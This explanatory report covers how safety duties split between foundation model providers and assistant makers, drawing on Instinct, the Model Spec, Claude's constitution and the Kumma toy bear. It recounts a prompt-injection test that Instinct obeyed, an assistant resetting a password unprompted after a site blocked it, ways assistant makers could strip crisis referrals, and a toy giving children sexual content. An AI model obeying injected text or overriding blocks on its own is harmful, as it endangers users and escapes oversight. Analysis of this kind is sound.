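# Who is responsible for safety when an AI assistant runs on another company's model

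## Assistants that run on another company's model

Many AI assistants run on another company's foundation model, a large AI model trained for general use. The model provider trains the model and supplies it to other companies, while the assistant maker builds and sells the assistant. Both shape how the assistant behaves, so it is unclear which of them should decide what it refuses to do, watch for misuse and harm, and set the values it acts on.

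Instinct is a prominent example. It is a personal assistant from Spear Street Technology, a San Francisco start-up founded by Noah Shinn, and people reach it by text message, WhatsApp, email or phone call instead of through an app. It uses its own phone and its own cloud computer to book trips, order groceries, cancel subscriptions and ring restaurants. Dotson (2026), in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*, reported on 28 September 2026 that investors had valued the company at $10 billion, four times the figure of a month before. Instinct then had little more than 100,000 users, all by invitation, according to 投中网's *硅谷最火00后，讲透了AI助理的5个非共识观点* (2026), a Chinese account of a long podcast interview with Shinn. Its competitors include OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, and Constantin (2026), in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants*,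 called Muse the closest comparison. OpenAI and Meta train their own foundation models, whereas 投中网 notes that Instinct has none.

It is harder to establish which models Instinct does use. Heath (2026), in *Two new AI assistants have Silicon Valley buzzing*, judged that it "seems to be orchestrating off-the-shelf models" with some fine-tuning, which is further training to change how a model behaves. This is consistent with the account in 投中网, which says Instinct uses the most capable models on the market for complex planning and cheaper ones for sorting and extracting information. Zeeb (2026), however, in *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)*, written for the rival assistant maker Vellum, describes a single "proprietary core model". Both descriptions could be true, since a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may well call the result its own. None of these writers names the models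 or their suppliers, so it is unclear whether Instinct buys from OpenAI or any other direct competitor.

According to the summary of the same interview in 虎嗅网's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026), Shinn said Instinct runs two safety systems separate from the main model. A firewall screens incoming material, and a gatekeeper checks actions before they take effect and can block them or ask the user to confirm. This is the company's own description, without test results.

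### The path of a request

Suppose a user texts that they need to be in New York tonight. The steps below are typical of such products, and Instinct's may differ in detail.

The assistant maker receives the user's message before the model provider sees any of it. The assistant maker can look up the user's calendar, location, past trips and saved card. Zeeb reads Instinct's terms as also covering screen captures, cursor movements and keyboard input. The assistant maker can also run its own filter on the message and block it before it reaches the model provider.

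Next, the assistant maker's software puts together the text for the model. It starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the assistant maker gives the model before the user says anything. The software then adds the user's message, any information it has looked up, and a list of available tools, such as a flight search or a payment function. It also picks which model to use. The provider can influence these choices only indirectly, through the usage rules its customers must accept.

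The bundle then travels through an API, the interface an assistant maker uses to send requests to a model and get answers back. Sometimes it goes through another company first. Kineto (2026), a small app, lists Amazon Bedrock and OpenRouter as services that pass its requests on to model providers. The provider's computers then hold all of the bundle's text, including the system prompt. How long the provider may keep that text, and who may read it, depends on the contract. The provider often cannot tell who the user is. InstantAI, another small app, tells its users that it sends providers no email address or account identifier, so a provider sees one business customer and doesn't know how many people use the app.

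Before the model answers, the provider can apply filters or send the request to a different model. Last Week in AI (2026) reported that when Anthropic receives requests for Claude Opus 5.5, it sends cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and sends biology requests to Opus 5 if its safeguards flag them. The model then responds, and its training affects which requests it refuses. The assistant maker can steer all this with its system prompt, but it cannot inspect or undo the provider's filters.

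The model returns only text, so the assistant maker's software must carry out any action. When the model's output calls for a flight search, that software runs the search and sends the results back through the API as new input. This loop may repeat dozens of times for one trip. The provider sees each tool call and whatever results the assistant maker returns, but it cannot independently verify what happened outside the API, such as whether the airline charged the card twice. The assistant maker can check every action before it takes effect, which is where Instinct's gatekeeper belongs. It can also edit or withhold the final reply. Smaller products layer their controls in the same order. InstantAI's terms, for example, describe a filter on the user's message, then the provider's own safety policies, then a review of the answer.

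The loop also lets outsiders influence the model. Any web page or email that the assistant reads becomes part of the model's input, and anyone can hide instructions in one. This is called prompt injection.

### Three duties

Safety work on an assistant involves three duties. Refusal means declining a request, whether through the model's training or a separate filter. Monitoring means watching real use for misuse, harm or malfunction, and acting on any problems found. Value specification means deciding and writing down how the assistant should behave and whose instructions it should follow when instructions conflict.

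Deciding what to refuse depends on information that is split between the two companies. One early user, the investor Anish Acharya, reported that Instinct reset a password on its own to complete a purchase after a site had blocked it, as Zeeb recounts. From the text alone, a customer recovering an account can look much like a thief taking one over. The assistant maker knows whose account it is, but the provider usually does not. The provider is better placed to handle questions about pathogens, because it trained the model, can test how much dangerous help it gives, and can train it to keep refusing when the user rephrases the question. A year-old start-up that sells travel bookings is unlikely to have the specialists for that.

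Monitoring divides along similar lines. A fraudster who spreads the work over five assistants shows up at each assistant maker as a handful of odd requests. If all five buy from the same provider, the provider has the whole set and may recognise the pattern, though without user identifiers it must go by the text. Consequences, on the other hand, reach the assistant maker. Zeeb collected three complaints from Instinct's first weeks of publicity in August 2026:

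- Claire Vo disconnected her Google account at 11 in the morning and received a summary of her inbox at 2 in the afternoon. The fault lay in Instinct's stored copies, where no model provider could have seen it. Instinct acknowledged the gap and added a deletion tool.
- Alex Cohen emailed himself malicious instructions as a test, and Instinct followed them. Here the model treated a stranger's text as a command, and the assistant maker's software had passed it along, so either company could have reduced the risk.
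- Katie Jacobs Stanton found that Instinct had sent an email for her without checking first. A confirmation step in the assistant maker's software would have caught it.

Zeeb's employer sells a competing product, but the complainants are public figures in the industry, and SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* relays similar reports from TechCrunch. All three complaints came before Shinn's interview about the firewall and the gatekeeper, and Instinct may have fixed the problems since. But complaints will probably become a weaker warning, because users don't see the text that assistants process in the background. Shinn expects this to be more than 90% of the text that such assistants process, 虎嗅网 reports.

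Value specification starts with the provider, which trains a general character into the model. Larger providers also publish a rulebook that ranks their own instructions above those of assistant makers and users. Neither settles what a good travel agent does, so the assistant maker has to decide when the assistant may interrupt someone, how much it may spend without asking, and whose interest comes first. Instinct shows how important the last decision can be. Shinn rejects advertising because an agent that answers to advertisers could become a dangerous tool for persuasion, and he plans to take a commission from merchants instead. But if two airlines pay different commissions, he will still face a milder version of the same problem. A provider can forbid its customers to deceive users, but it will not know what each airline pays unless someone writes that into the prompt.

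Even if each company does its own part well, the assistant could still cause harm. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each company typically sees and controls only what it manages, and that harm can come from the way the parts combine. Their example is an invented workplace chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis, and a downloaded model writes a therapeutic reply. The passing complaint ends up as a formal report to the employer. Testing the model alone would miss this, and testing the classifier might too. The assistant maker is best placed to test the whole product, but when a test fails, the maker needs the model provider's help to find out whether the model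 was the cause.

Contracts can also shift responsibility to users, who have even less information because they see neither the system prompt nor the provider's filters. According to Zeeb, Instinct's terms appoint it as the user's agent, able to make binding agreements, and leave the user responsible for what follows. Norton's *Is Instinct safe to use?* quotes a clause that leaves the user and the merchant to resolve disputes over a purchase, though the article also promotes a rival assistant.

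### Three ways to supply a model

How much of each duty a provider can carry out depends on where the model runs. The New York request went through an API, and the provider ran the model throughout, so it could add a filter overnight, replace the model, or cut the customer off.

A provider can also adapt a model for one customer and host the result. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, offers this for its model Inkling through a platform called Tinker, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported. The platform trains the model further on the customer's examples of the behaviour it wants. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* allow the company to access and copy those examples as needed to provide the service and comply with the law. So a host can, within its contract, check the training data and test the adapted model before it goes into use.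 These checks are needed because fine-tuning can weaken refusals that the provider trained in. Some customers want to run the adapted model on machines they control, in which case the provider may also be unable to see the traffic.

In the last arrangement, the provider publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Inkling is also available this way. The provider has to do its safety work before release, apart from what it can write into a licence. Thinking Machines' terms limit customers to lawful purposes even with fine-tuned models they download, but a supplier cannot monitor what happens on someone else's computers. Open weights let outside auditors examine the model directly, though Neumann and Singh caution that the software around it may stay closed.

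| What the provider can still do | API | Adapted model that the provider hosts | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Train them in and add live filters | Train them in, recheck them after fine-tuning, add live filters | Train them in before release, knowing that others can remove them |
| Monitoring | Watch requests and answers, but not outcomes | The same, as far as the contract allows | Nothing directly; it depends on reports from others |
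| Value specification | Train general rules, revise them, and enforce them by ending access | Set limits on what the customer may retrain | Train initial values and write licence terms, with no way to update copies |

A single assistant can mix these arrangements, and Instinct probably does. Shinn says that relying entirely on APIs for the most capable models would cost too much for a free service, and that Instinct has built its own system for running models. 投中网 adds that Instinct keeps buying specialised AI chips. This suggests that Instinct runs some downloaded models itself and uses others through APIs. If so, only Instinct could reconstruct a whole task, such as the trip to New York. The provider that handles the difficult planning would see fragments of it, and the provider whose weights Instinct downloaded would see nothing.

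### When the supplier is also a rival

When OpenAI sells model access to a company whose assistant competes with Dots, it is a vertically integrated provider, meaning that it supplies a rival while competing with it for the same customers. This creates a conflict of interest, because the powers a provider needs for safety can also be used against a competitor. Monitoring can reveal how a rival's product works and which features its customers use. A new filter can stop fraud but also make the rival's assistant clumsier than the provider's own. If the provider suspends a rival for breaking the rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the breach was serious or a pretext. The assistant maker, in turn, has an incentive to call any inconvenient safety rule an attack on competition.

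The supplier also has power over Instinct through price, since the research firm Sacra lists running foundation models among Instinct's costs. Instinct similarly depends on Meta, because it reaches many of its users through Meta's WhatsApp, and 投中网 points out that Meta could restrict that access. Taking away all of a provider's safety powers because it competes with the companies it supplies would remove controls that only it can operate, but giving it full discretion over those powers would let it decide how well its rivals' products work.

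Telephone regulation is a useful comparison, which David Lawrence has also drawn for AI. Telephone companies long owned networks that their rivals had to use, and they sometimes cited network safety as a reason to keep those rivals out. Regulators had to decide which of these safety claims were sound, what each company owed the other, and who had to act when harm passed through both companies.

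## The rules model providers set for assistant makers

Model providers wrote most of the rules that divide safety work between them and assistant makers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its rulebook the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. Both companies, like Google, also have usage policies and commercial terms that bind assistant makers as customers.

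### Who can overrule whom

OpenAI last revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the revision by saying that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement where their instructions run out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that organise the new text: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, assistant makers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged", so the previous edition remains a good guide to how that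 order works.

In that edition, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules have the highest. They appear only in the Spec and its detailed policies, and no message in a conversation can override them, even one from OpenAI. System rules come next, and OpenAI can vary these by product or by the user's age. Below them are the assistant maker's instructions, then the user's, and then guidelines, which context can override even without an explicit instruction to do so. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

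Under the Spec, web pages, emails and tool results have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants them some. A model that followed the Spec would therefore have ignored the commands Alex Cohen emailed to himself when he tested Instinct. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

To settle a conflict, the model gathers every instruction that might apply and discards any that contradicts the wording or implied intent of a higher-ranking instruction. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction.

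This leaves the assistant maker free to set the tone, restrict the topics and switch off many of the model's defaults. OpenAI trusts that assistant makers who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". That is plausible for a travel assistant that refuses to discuss trains, because users will notice and leave. It is much less plausible for restrictions that users cannot see, and most users never see the system prompt. OpenAI can likewise insert system messages that assistant makers may not know about.

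Assistant makers cannot override OpenAI's "red lines", which apply wherever its models run and rule out help with serious harms such as terrorism, child abuse, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance. For its own consumer products only, OpenAI also commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and to never letting customisation override anything in the Spec above the level of a guideline. It encourages assistant makers to adopt these commitments but does not require it, subject to its usage policies. It adds that users can always get a transparent experience from OpenAI's own products. This safeguard is awkward for an assistant maker that competes with ChatGPT or Dots, because it amounts to advising users to switch to the supplier.

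According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's January 2026 constitution replaced a 2023 list of principles drawn from sources such as the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Anthropic now explains its reasoning at length, hoping that Claude will understand the considerations well enough to construct the rules itself. The constitution still sets a few hard constraints. One is that Claude must never give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision, if anything, increased the difference.

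Anthropic names three "principals" whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the assistant makers who build on its API (called "operators"), and the end users. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats an employer, following reasonable instructions without demanding reasons. Within Anthropic's usage policies, an operator can change Claude's defaults, restrict what it helps with, or give users more latitude, but cannot turn Claude against its users. Regardless of the operator's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should also point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk.

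| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Order of authority | OpenAI's root and system rules, then the assistant maker, then the user, then guidelines | Anthropic, then the assistant maker, then the user, though Claude may depart from this order |
| What the assistant maker may change | Defaults below system level, such as tone and range of topics | Defaults, restrictions and user permissions, within the usage policies |
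| What it can never change | Root and system rules | Hard constraints and the limits Anthropic sets on operators |
| What the user keeps against it | The protection of root and system rules; further commitments only in OpenAI's own products | A referral when life is at risk, notice of what Claude will not do, honesty about being an AI |

Both companies give themselves the highest priority. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany credits Anthropic with disclosing that its own interests generally take precedence over those of operators and users. A provider needs some precedence to enforce any safety rule. But if it also sells an assistant that competes with its customers' products, it has to persuade those customers that the interests it puts first don't include its market share.

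The provider can also rewrite the rules at any time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that a revision on 18 August 2026, ten weeks before the October one, clarified how assistants should relate to teenagers. In October OpenAI also changed the rule that a model should control the side effects of its actions, moving it from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regretted the change but relayed Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference. Assistant makers have no vote on such changes, and may have to retest products they tested against the August rules.

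### A companion that may not mention crisis services

Suppose a company sells a companion assistant, a chatbot that people talk to as they would to a friend. In the system prompt, the company instructs the model never to mention crisis services. A user then writes that they are suicidal.

If the companion runs on Claude, the constitution covers the case almost directly. A life is at risk, so Claude should tell the user where to get help despite the company's instruction. The company's other choices still apply, so Claude can keep the companion's name and warm manner while giving the referral.

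The Model Spec leads to the same answer, but less directly. OpenAI's commitment to safety-critical information does not help, because it binds only OpenAI's own products. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the February 2025 edition, lists "Do not encourage self-harm" separately from a user-level default to support people in mental health discussions. The company can override that default but not the ban on encouraging self-harm, if the ban is among what OpenAI calls its hard rules. The company could reply that silence about a hotline encourages nothing. That reply is weak because, under OpenAI's guidance on self-harm, the model should also offer crisis resources when possible, and an order to withhold them defeats the purpose of the ban even if it respects the wording. Under the Spec's test of implied intent, the model should disregard the order.

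This has been slightly less certain since October. Mowshowitz reports that, in explaining the purpose of root rules, OpenAI now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on private information and breaches of the law. He also found most of the key elements still in place, so the answer probably stands.

How the model actually responds depends on its training. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to the 988 hotline in the United States, to Samaritans in Britain, and to an international directory elsewhere. OpenAI describes this as built into the model's behaviour, so some of it probably carries over to models sold through the API. But OpenAI acknowledges that in rare cases its models do not respond as intended. In ChatGPT, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) catch some of these failures by blocking replies that go against the safety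 training. An assistant maker cannot assume that its own product has the same classifiers.

The company might have a good reason for its instruction. Perhaps clinicians run the service and a nurse takes over such conversations within a minute, or the app operates in a country where calling the emergency number brings the police. The model cannot check any of this. OpenAI notes that a model used through the API cannot tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer. A provider therefore needs one rule for both careful clinics and careless start-ups. It makes sense for the provider to insist on the referral, because an unnecessary phone number does the clinic little harm, while a missing one could lead to the death of the start-up's user.

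The assistant maker can still bypass both documents. A simple filter in its own software could delete the phone number from the reply. It could also send conversations about suicide to a downloaded model with weaker training. The October Spec includes a new rule that a model should not evade restrictions by delegating a task, but here the assistant maker's software delegates the task before OpenAI's model receives anything, so only a contract can forbid it.

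### What the contracts ask of assistant makers

The terms described here date from 2025. Providers revise their contracts as readily as their rulebooks, so these terms are a better guide to the general pattern than to the current wording.

Anthropic required any consumer-facing chatbot to disclose that it was an AI. It also required a qualified professional to review advice in fields such as law, health care or finance before it reached consumers. Organisations serving minors had to add their own safeguards, such as age checks, content filters and monitoring. OpenAI's usage policies prohibited promoting or facilitating suicide and self-harm, and giving tailored legal or medical advice without involving a licensed professional. Google's terms for the Gemini API barred customers from using it in any service directed at people under 18 or likely to attract them.

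Most of these tasks fall to the assistant maker because the provider usually cannot do them. Age is the clearest example. OpenAI's principles for users under 18 put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encourage offline relationships and support. The Spec's system level allows OpenAI to apply stricter rules to younger users. But when a teenager writes to another company's companion, OpenAI receives the text without a date of birth. Unless the companion's maker checks the user's age and passes it on, the principles may never take effect.

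The contracts give the suicidal user only limited protection. A ban on facilitating self-harm clearly covers an app that gives out methods, but may not cover one that hides a crisis phone number. The provider enforces the policy, so it is the first to decide how to interpret the ban. Providers could close the gap left by the filter with a term that requires every companion product to show local crisis information and forbids the maker to remove it from the model's replies.

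The commercial terms also shift the cost of failure to the assistant's maker. All three providers promised to defend paying customers against certain claims that the model's output infringed someone's intellectual property, but not against claims over a user's injury or death. OpenAI's business terms did not guarantee that the service would be accurate or free of errors, and they capped the company's liability at roughly what the customer had paid over the previous year. They also required the customer to cover OpenAI against outside claims arising from the customer's application. If a companion's maker had paid $50,000 for the model in that year, it could recover at most about that much from OpenAI, even if a court had ordered it to pay a family several million. The cap applies only between the two companies and does not stop the family from suing the provider.

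This allocation gives the assistant maker a strong motive to test its product, which a small start-up needs. It also weakens the provider's motive to fix model faults that appear only in other companies' products. But if the start-up goes bankrupt, its promise to cover the provider's losses is worth nothing, so the provider has at least some reason to care who its customers are.

### What a provider can monitor

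To catch customers who break its policies, a provider runs classifiers over requests and answers. These can block a reply at once or flag it for later review, which requires a stored copy. By default in 2025, OpenAI kept API traffic for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and Google kept Gemini API traffic for 55 days. Anthropic could keep material for up to two years if its checks had flagged it as a violation.

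Stored requests are useful partly because each one includes the system prompt. If a journalist reports that a companion app hides crisis services, a provider with 30 days of stored requests can search for similar instructions across all its customers that afternoon, and might find four more apps with the same line in their prompts. Neither the journalist nor the companies behind those four apps could run that search.

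Monitoring individual users is harder. OpenAI has asked assistant makers to attach a stable identifier to each end user's requests, preferably a scrambled form of the username or email address, so that it can recognise repeated abuse without learning who the person is. Identifiers also let the provider block a single abusive account. Without them, it may have to choose between tolerating the abuse and suspending the whole customer, as OpenAI suspended the toy maker FoloToy. Suspending a companion app cuts off all its users on the same day, including those who depend on the companion most.

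Some customers negotiate an agreement that the provider will store nothing. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company documents, recorded an OpenAI article dated 19 August 2026 and titled "Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models", so such agreements seem to be available for the strongest models too. Hospitals have reason to want one because they handle patient records, as do assistant makers whose supplier is also their competitor and could otherwise hold their data.

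Under such an agreement, a classifier can still check each request as it passes through, but the provider cannot search last month's prompts for an instruction it learned about today, or run a better classifier over old traffic to find what the previous one missed. If a family complains in March about a conversation in January, only the assistant maker can produce the text, and it may have the most to hide. A user's messages may also grow darker over three weeks while each looks unremarkable on its own, and the provider will see the trend only if the assistant maker includes the earlier messages in its requests.

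### Two proposals for dividing the work

Model providers wrote all of the rules described so far. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS, has attempted a common scheme in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which its governing board approved on 26 May 2026. The central principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI complains that after an incident, the model provider currently blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its tenant, and the application team blames the limits of the model.

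CoSAI's framework splits an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model. Tables for each layer assign tasks to companies by role, so each company knows in advance what it has to fix. CoSAI gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider is accountable for the isolation that limits the damage, and the application developer for input checks and the controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data and handling the incident.

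In the companion's case, however, the tables could make either company accountable. The model provider is accountable for "content filtering and moderation" and the application developer for "application safety systems", and a missing crisis referral fits either description. One could divide the failure further, making the companion's maker accountable for the instruction and the provider for a model that obeyed it. That seems fair and matches CoSAI's treatment of prompt injection, but it determines who must fix what afterward without deciding whose view should have prevailed during the conversation.

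CoSAI also had business software in mind. Its tables have a single column for the "end user/organization" and make that party responsible for carrying out content filtering. In a bank, the bank's own staff would do this. A consumer companion has no such organisation behind the user, and nobody would assign the filtering to a person in crisis, so the task has to pass to the assistant maker, which is already in the developer's column. The single-party principle also weakens for autonomous products, because CoSAI has the application developer share accountability with the supplier of the agent software when agents act with little supervision. Instinct may well be such an agent.

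*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, designed to work alongside the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST. It bases responsibility for safety tasks on ability instead of job titles. Under the profile, an organisation should take on a task if it has enough information or capability to act constructively, or could develop the capability. It should also do so if it has substantially more information or capability than others in the chain.

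Because either condition is enough, two companies can owe the same duty. CoSAI tries to prevent such overlap, but the overlap helps the suicidal user. The provider can train a model to recognise suicidal intent and test it on thousands of varied conversations. The start-up that makes the companion knows the user's country, perhaps their age, and what they wrote last week. Each has enough to act on, so this principle requires both to act, and neither can use the other's duty as an excuse. Inexperience does not excuse the start-up either, because it could hire a clinician or buy a tested crisis-response tool.

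On this reading, the companion maker's instruction violates the principle. The principle does not cover whether the provider's model may override that instruction, but the Model Spec and the constitution do. A provider could adopt the principle in full and still leave the final decision to its customer.

Assigning responsibility according to who has information also creates two bad incentives. A provider that agrees to store nothing could argue that it is less responsible because it knows less. If a provider wants to study a rival, it could argue that its duty to protect users entitles it to their ages, histories and full conversations. The companion case needs far less data. The assistant maker could tell the provider that the product is a companion and whether the user is a minor, and the provider could send an alert whenever its classifier detects suicidal intent. The assistant maker would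 then know when to step in, and the provider could apply its rules for teenagers without keeping any conversations.

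## The Kumma toy bear and the models behind it

Kumma is a $99 talking teddy bear sold by FoloToy, a Singapore company. A speaker inside the bear sends what the child says to a foundation model and plays back the reply. In November 2025 an American consumer group, the US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), reported that Kumma would talk at length about sex and say where to find knives. OpenAI, which supplied the bear's default model, then cut off FoloToy's access to its models.

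### What the testers heard

PIRG published *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) on 13 November 2025. The testers bought four toys with chatbots inside: Kumma; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio (unrelated to xAI's Grok model); Miko 3, a wheeled robot; and Robot MINI, which could not stay online long enough for a full test. They asked the other three about dangerous household objects, drugs, violence and sex, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting.

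Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another model on FoloToy's website. On GPT-4o, it told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes adding that they should ask an adult. When they briefly raised a mature topic, it tended to give some information and then change the subject. In longer conversations, it stayed on such topics and expanded on them. After a tester mentioned "kink", Kumma listed several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations, it introduced sexual role play between teachers and students and between parents and children. The testers also switched Kumma to Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and asked how to light a match. Kumma gave four steps, then warned them never to play with matches alone.

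Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask about kink, and that the toys gave different answers to the same question at different times. Their tests show what Kumma could say, but not how often a child would hear it.

The other two toys did better, though both said where to find plastic bags, and Miko 3 also said where to find matches. Curio's rocket stayed within its limits even in long conversations. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so the rocket probably relied at least partly on the same supplier as Kumma. Miko 3 retained almost nothing between prompts, which made it less engaging but gave conversations little chance to drift. OpenAI had warned in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in longer conversations, so FoloToy could have tested for this before selling the bear.

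### Suspension, audit and return

OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG's report (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). OpenAI said FoloToy had violated its policies, which forbid using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18, but did not disclose the terms of the suspension. FoloToy told PIRG that it had stopped selling all its products and was auditing their safety (AFP, *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*).

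The audit took about a week. On Monday 24 November, FoloToy announced that it was selling its toys again. Around the same time, AFP found Kumma on the company's website at the old price. According to the site, the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

OpenAI probably never restored FoloToy's access. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore inferred that it had, because FoloToy's website offered two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 as options for Kumma. Neither company answered his questions. In March 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy continued to advertise GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it didn't have, or it may have obtained access under another name.

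FoloToy said the audit had led it to strengthen its content moderation and add safety rules through its cloud system. That could mean a new filter or just a longer system prompt. Landymore suspected that most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o.

PIRG's later tests are better evidence. Harding reported that by 12 December 2025 Kumma no longer explained kinks or how to light a match. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, and this time Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they went on for longer. So FoloToy fixed the problem, at least for the questions PIRG asked. But it changed its safeguards and the models it offered at about the same time, so outsiders cannot tell which change helped. If the improvement came mostly from the new model, Kumma could become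 unsafe again the next time FoloToy changes supplier.

### Which company failed at what

FoloToy was mainly responsible for the bear answering questions about knives and pills. A general-purpose model should tell an adult where people usually keep kitchen knives. But FoloToy knew that the person asking was likely to be a small child, so it should have blocked the answer or instructed the model to refuse. FoloToy was also mainly responsible for the bear's instructions about matches, because it chose to put Mistral's model in a teddy bear.

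Both companies failed to ensure that the bear refused sexual conversations. FoloToy needed a filter that worked throughout a long conversation. But OpenAI knew that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations, and a model that produces sexual scenes between parents and children unprompted is malfunctioning regardless of the user's age.

Both companies also failed at monitoring. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitored its services for violations, yet it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG had published its findings. A few test conversations are easy to miss among millions, but if FoloToy's system prompt described a talking teddy bear, it should have been easier to find. FoloToy's failure is better documented. It advertised a dashboard for parents to monitor their child's experience, but the testers found that the dashboard gave no information about how the child used the bear. Curio gave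 parents full transcripts. None of the toys alerted parents automatically when a conversation turned to a worrying subject.

FoloToy was the first party responsible for specifying Kumma's values. It had Kumma introduce itself as "your best AI friend", but its website did not claim robust safeguards to keep the conversation suitable for children. OpenAI's position was contradictory. It told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, while its usage policies required the companies building on them to keep minors safe. It also told Harding that products aimed at children must comply with the US children's privacy law, COPPA, and obtain parental consent. The first rule would forbid a talking toy for a four-year-old, but the others allow for such toys. FoloToy did not meet even the weaker requirement to obtain parental consent, since the testers could start talking to Kumma without giving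 it.

### Signing up to build a toy bear

PIRG next examined how toy makers get access to AI models in *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, published on 2 March 2026. According to Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, the testers signed up as developers with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. The first four asked only for basic information, such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers planned to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot simulating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

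OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic bars everyone under 18. Yet PIRG found more than 20 toys that reportedly used OpenAI's models, according to da Costa's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. It also found at least five billed as using Gemini, which Google bans from products for minors.

These counts depend partly on toy makers' own claims, which may be wrong. The Chinese company Alilo, for example, advertised its Smart AI Bunny as running on GPT-4o mini. OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API traffic from its domain. Alilo could have bought access through an intermediary, used an account under another name, or made a false claim. In the first two cases, OpenAI would be supplying a children's toy without knowing who made it.

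Google may have known that at least one toy maker was using Gemini. Murray and colleagues noticed a Google case study that seemed to imply that Gemini helped provide the safeguards in Miko's products. Miko markets the Miko 3 for ages five to ten. Using a model to check a toy's answers is probably safer than using it to write them, but a blanket ban on products for minors does not appear to allow either.

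In response to the March study, OpenAI said that its policies apply to every developer, that it acts against violators, and that it runs classifiers to help prevent harm to minors. These measures apply after a developer has access and do not explain why OpenAI asked so little beforehand. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the study, argued that AI companies were leaving child safety to "unvetted third parties and walking away".

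### Whether providers could vet developers

Providers have a reasonable case against inspecting every developer. Large numbers of people sign up, many never release a product, and a dishonest applicant can lie. A developer might also build a homework app and later put the same software into a stuffed toy. Manual review would slow small companies more than a toy maker like Mattel, which announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025. It could also force developers to reveal their plans to a supplier that might later compete with them.

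None of this justifies not asking whether a product is for children. Anthropic already asks, and the answer reveals very little to a potential competitor. Cross said that if she were a provider, she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making something for children. With that list, a provider could limit closer checks to a small group of customers. It could ask them for the intended age range and the results of long test conversations, and apply stricter filters to their traffic. The checks could wait until a product was about to go on sale, so they wouldn't affect people experimenting at home.

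Some developers would lie, but a false answer would give the provider a clear reason to end the contract. Providers could also check the answers against what they can already see, such as the system prompt. A prompt that tells the model to be a cuddly bear would cast doubt on a claim that the product is for adults. Telephone regulators have likewise required companies to know who their customers are.

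### What suspension could achieve

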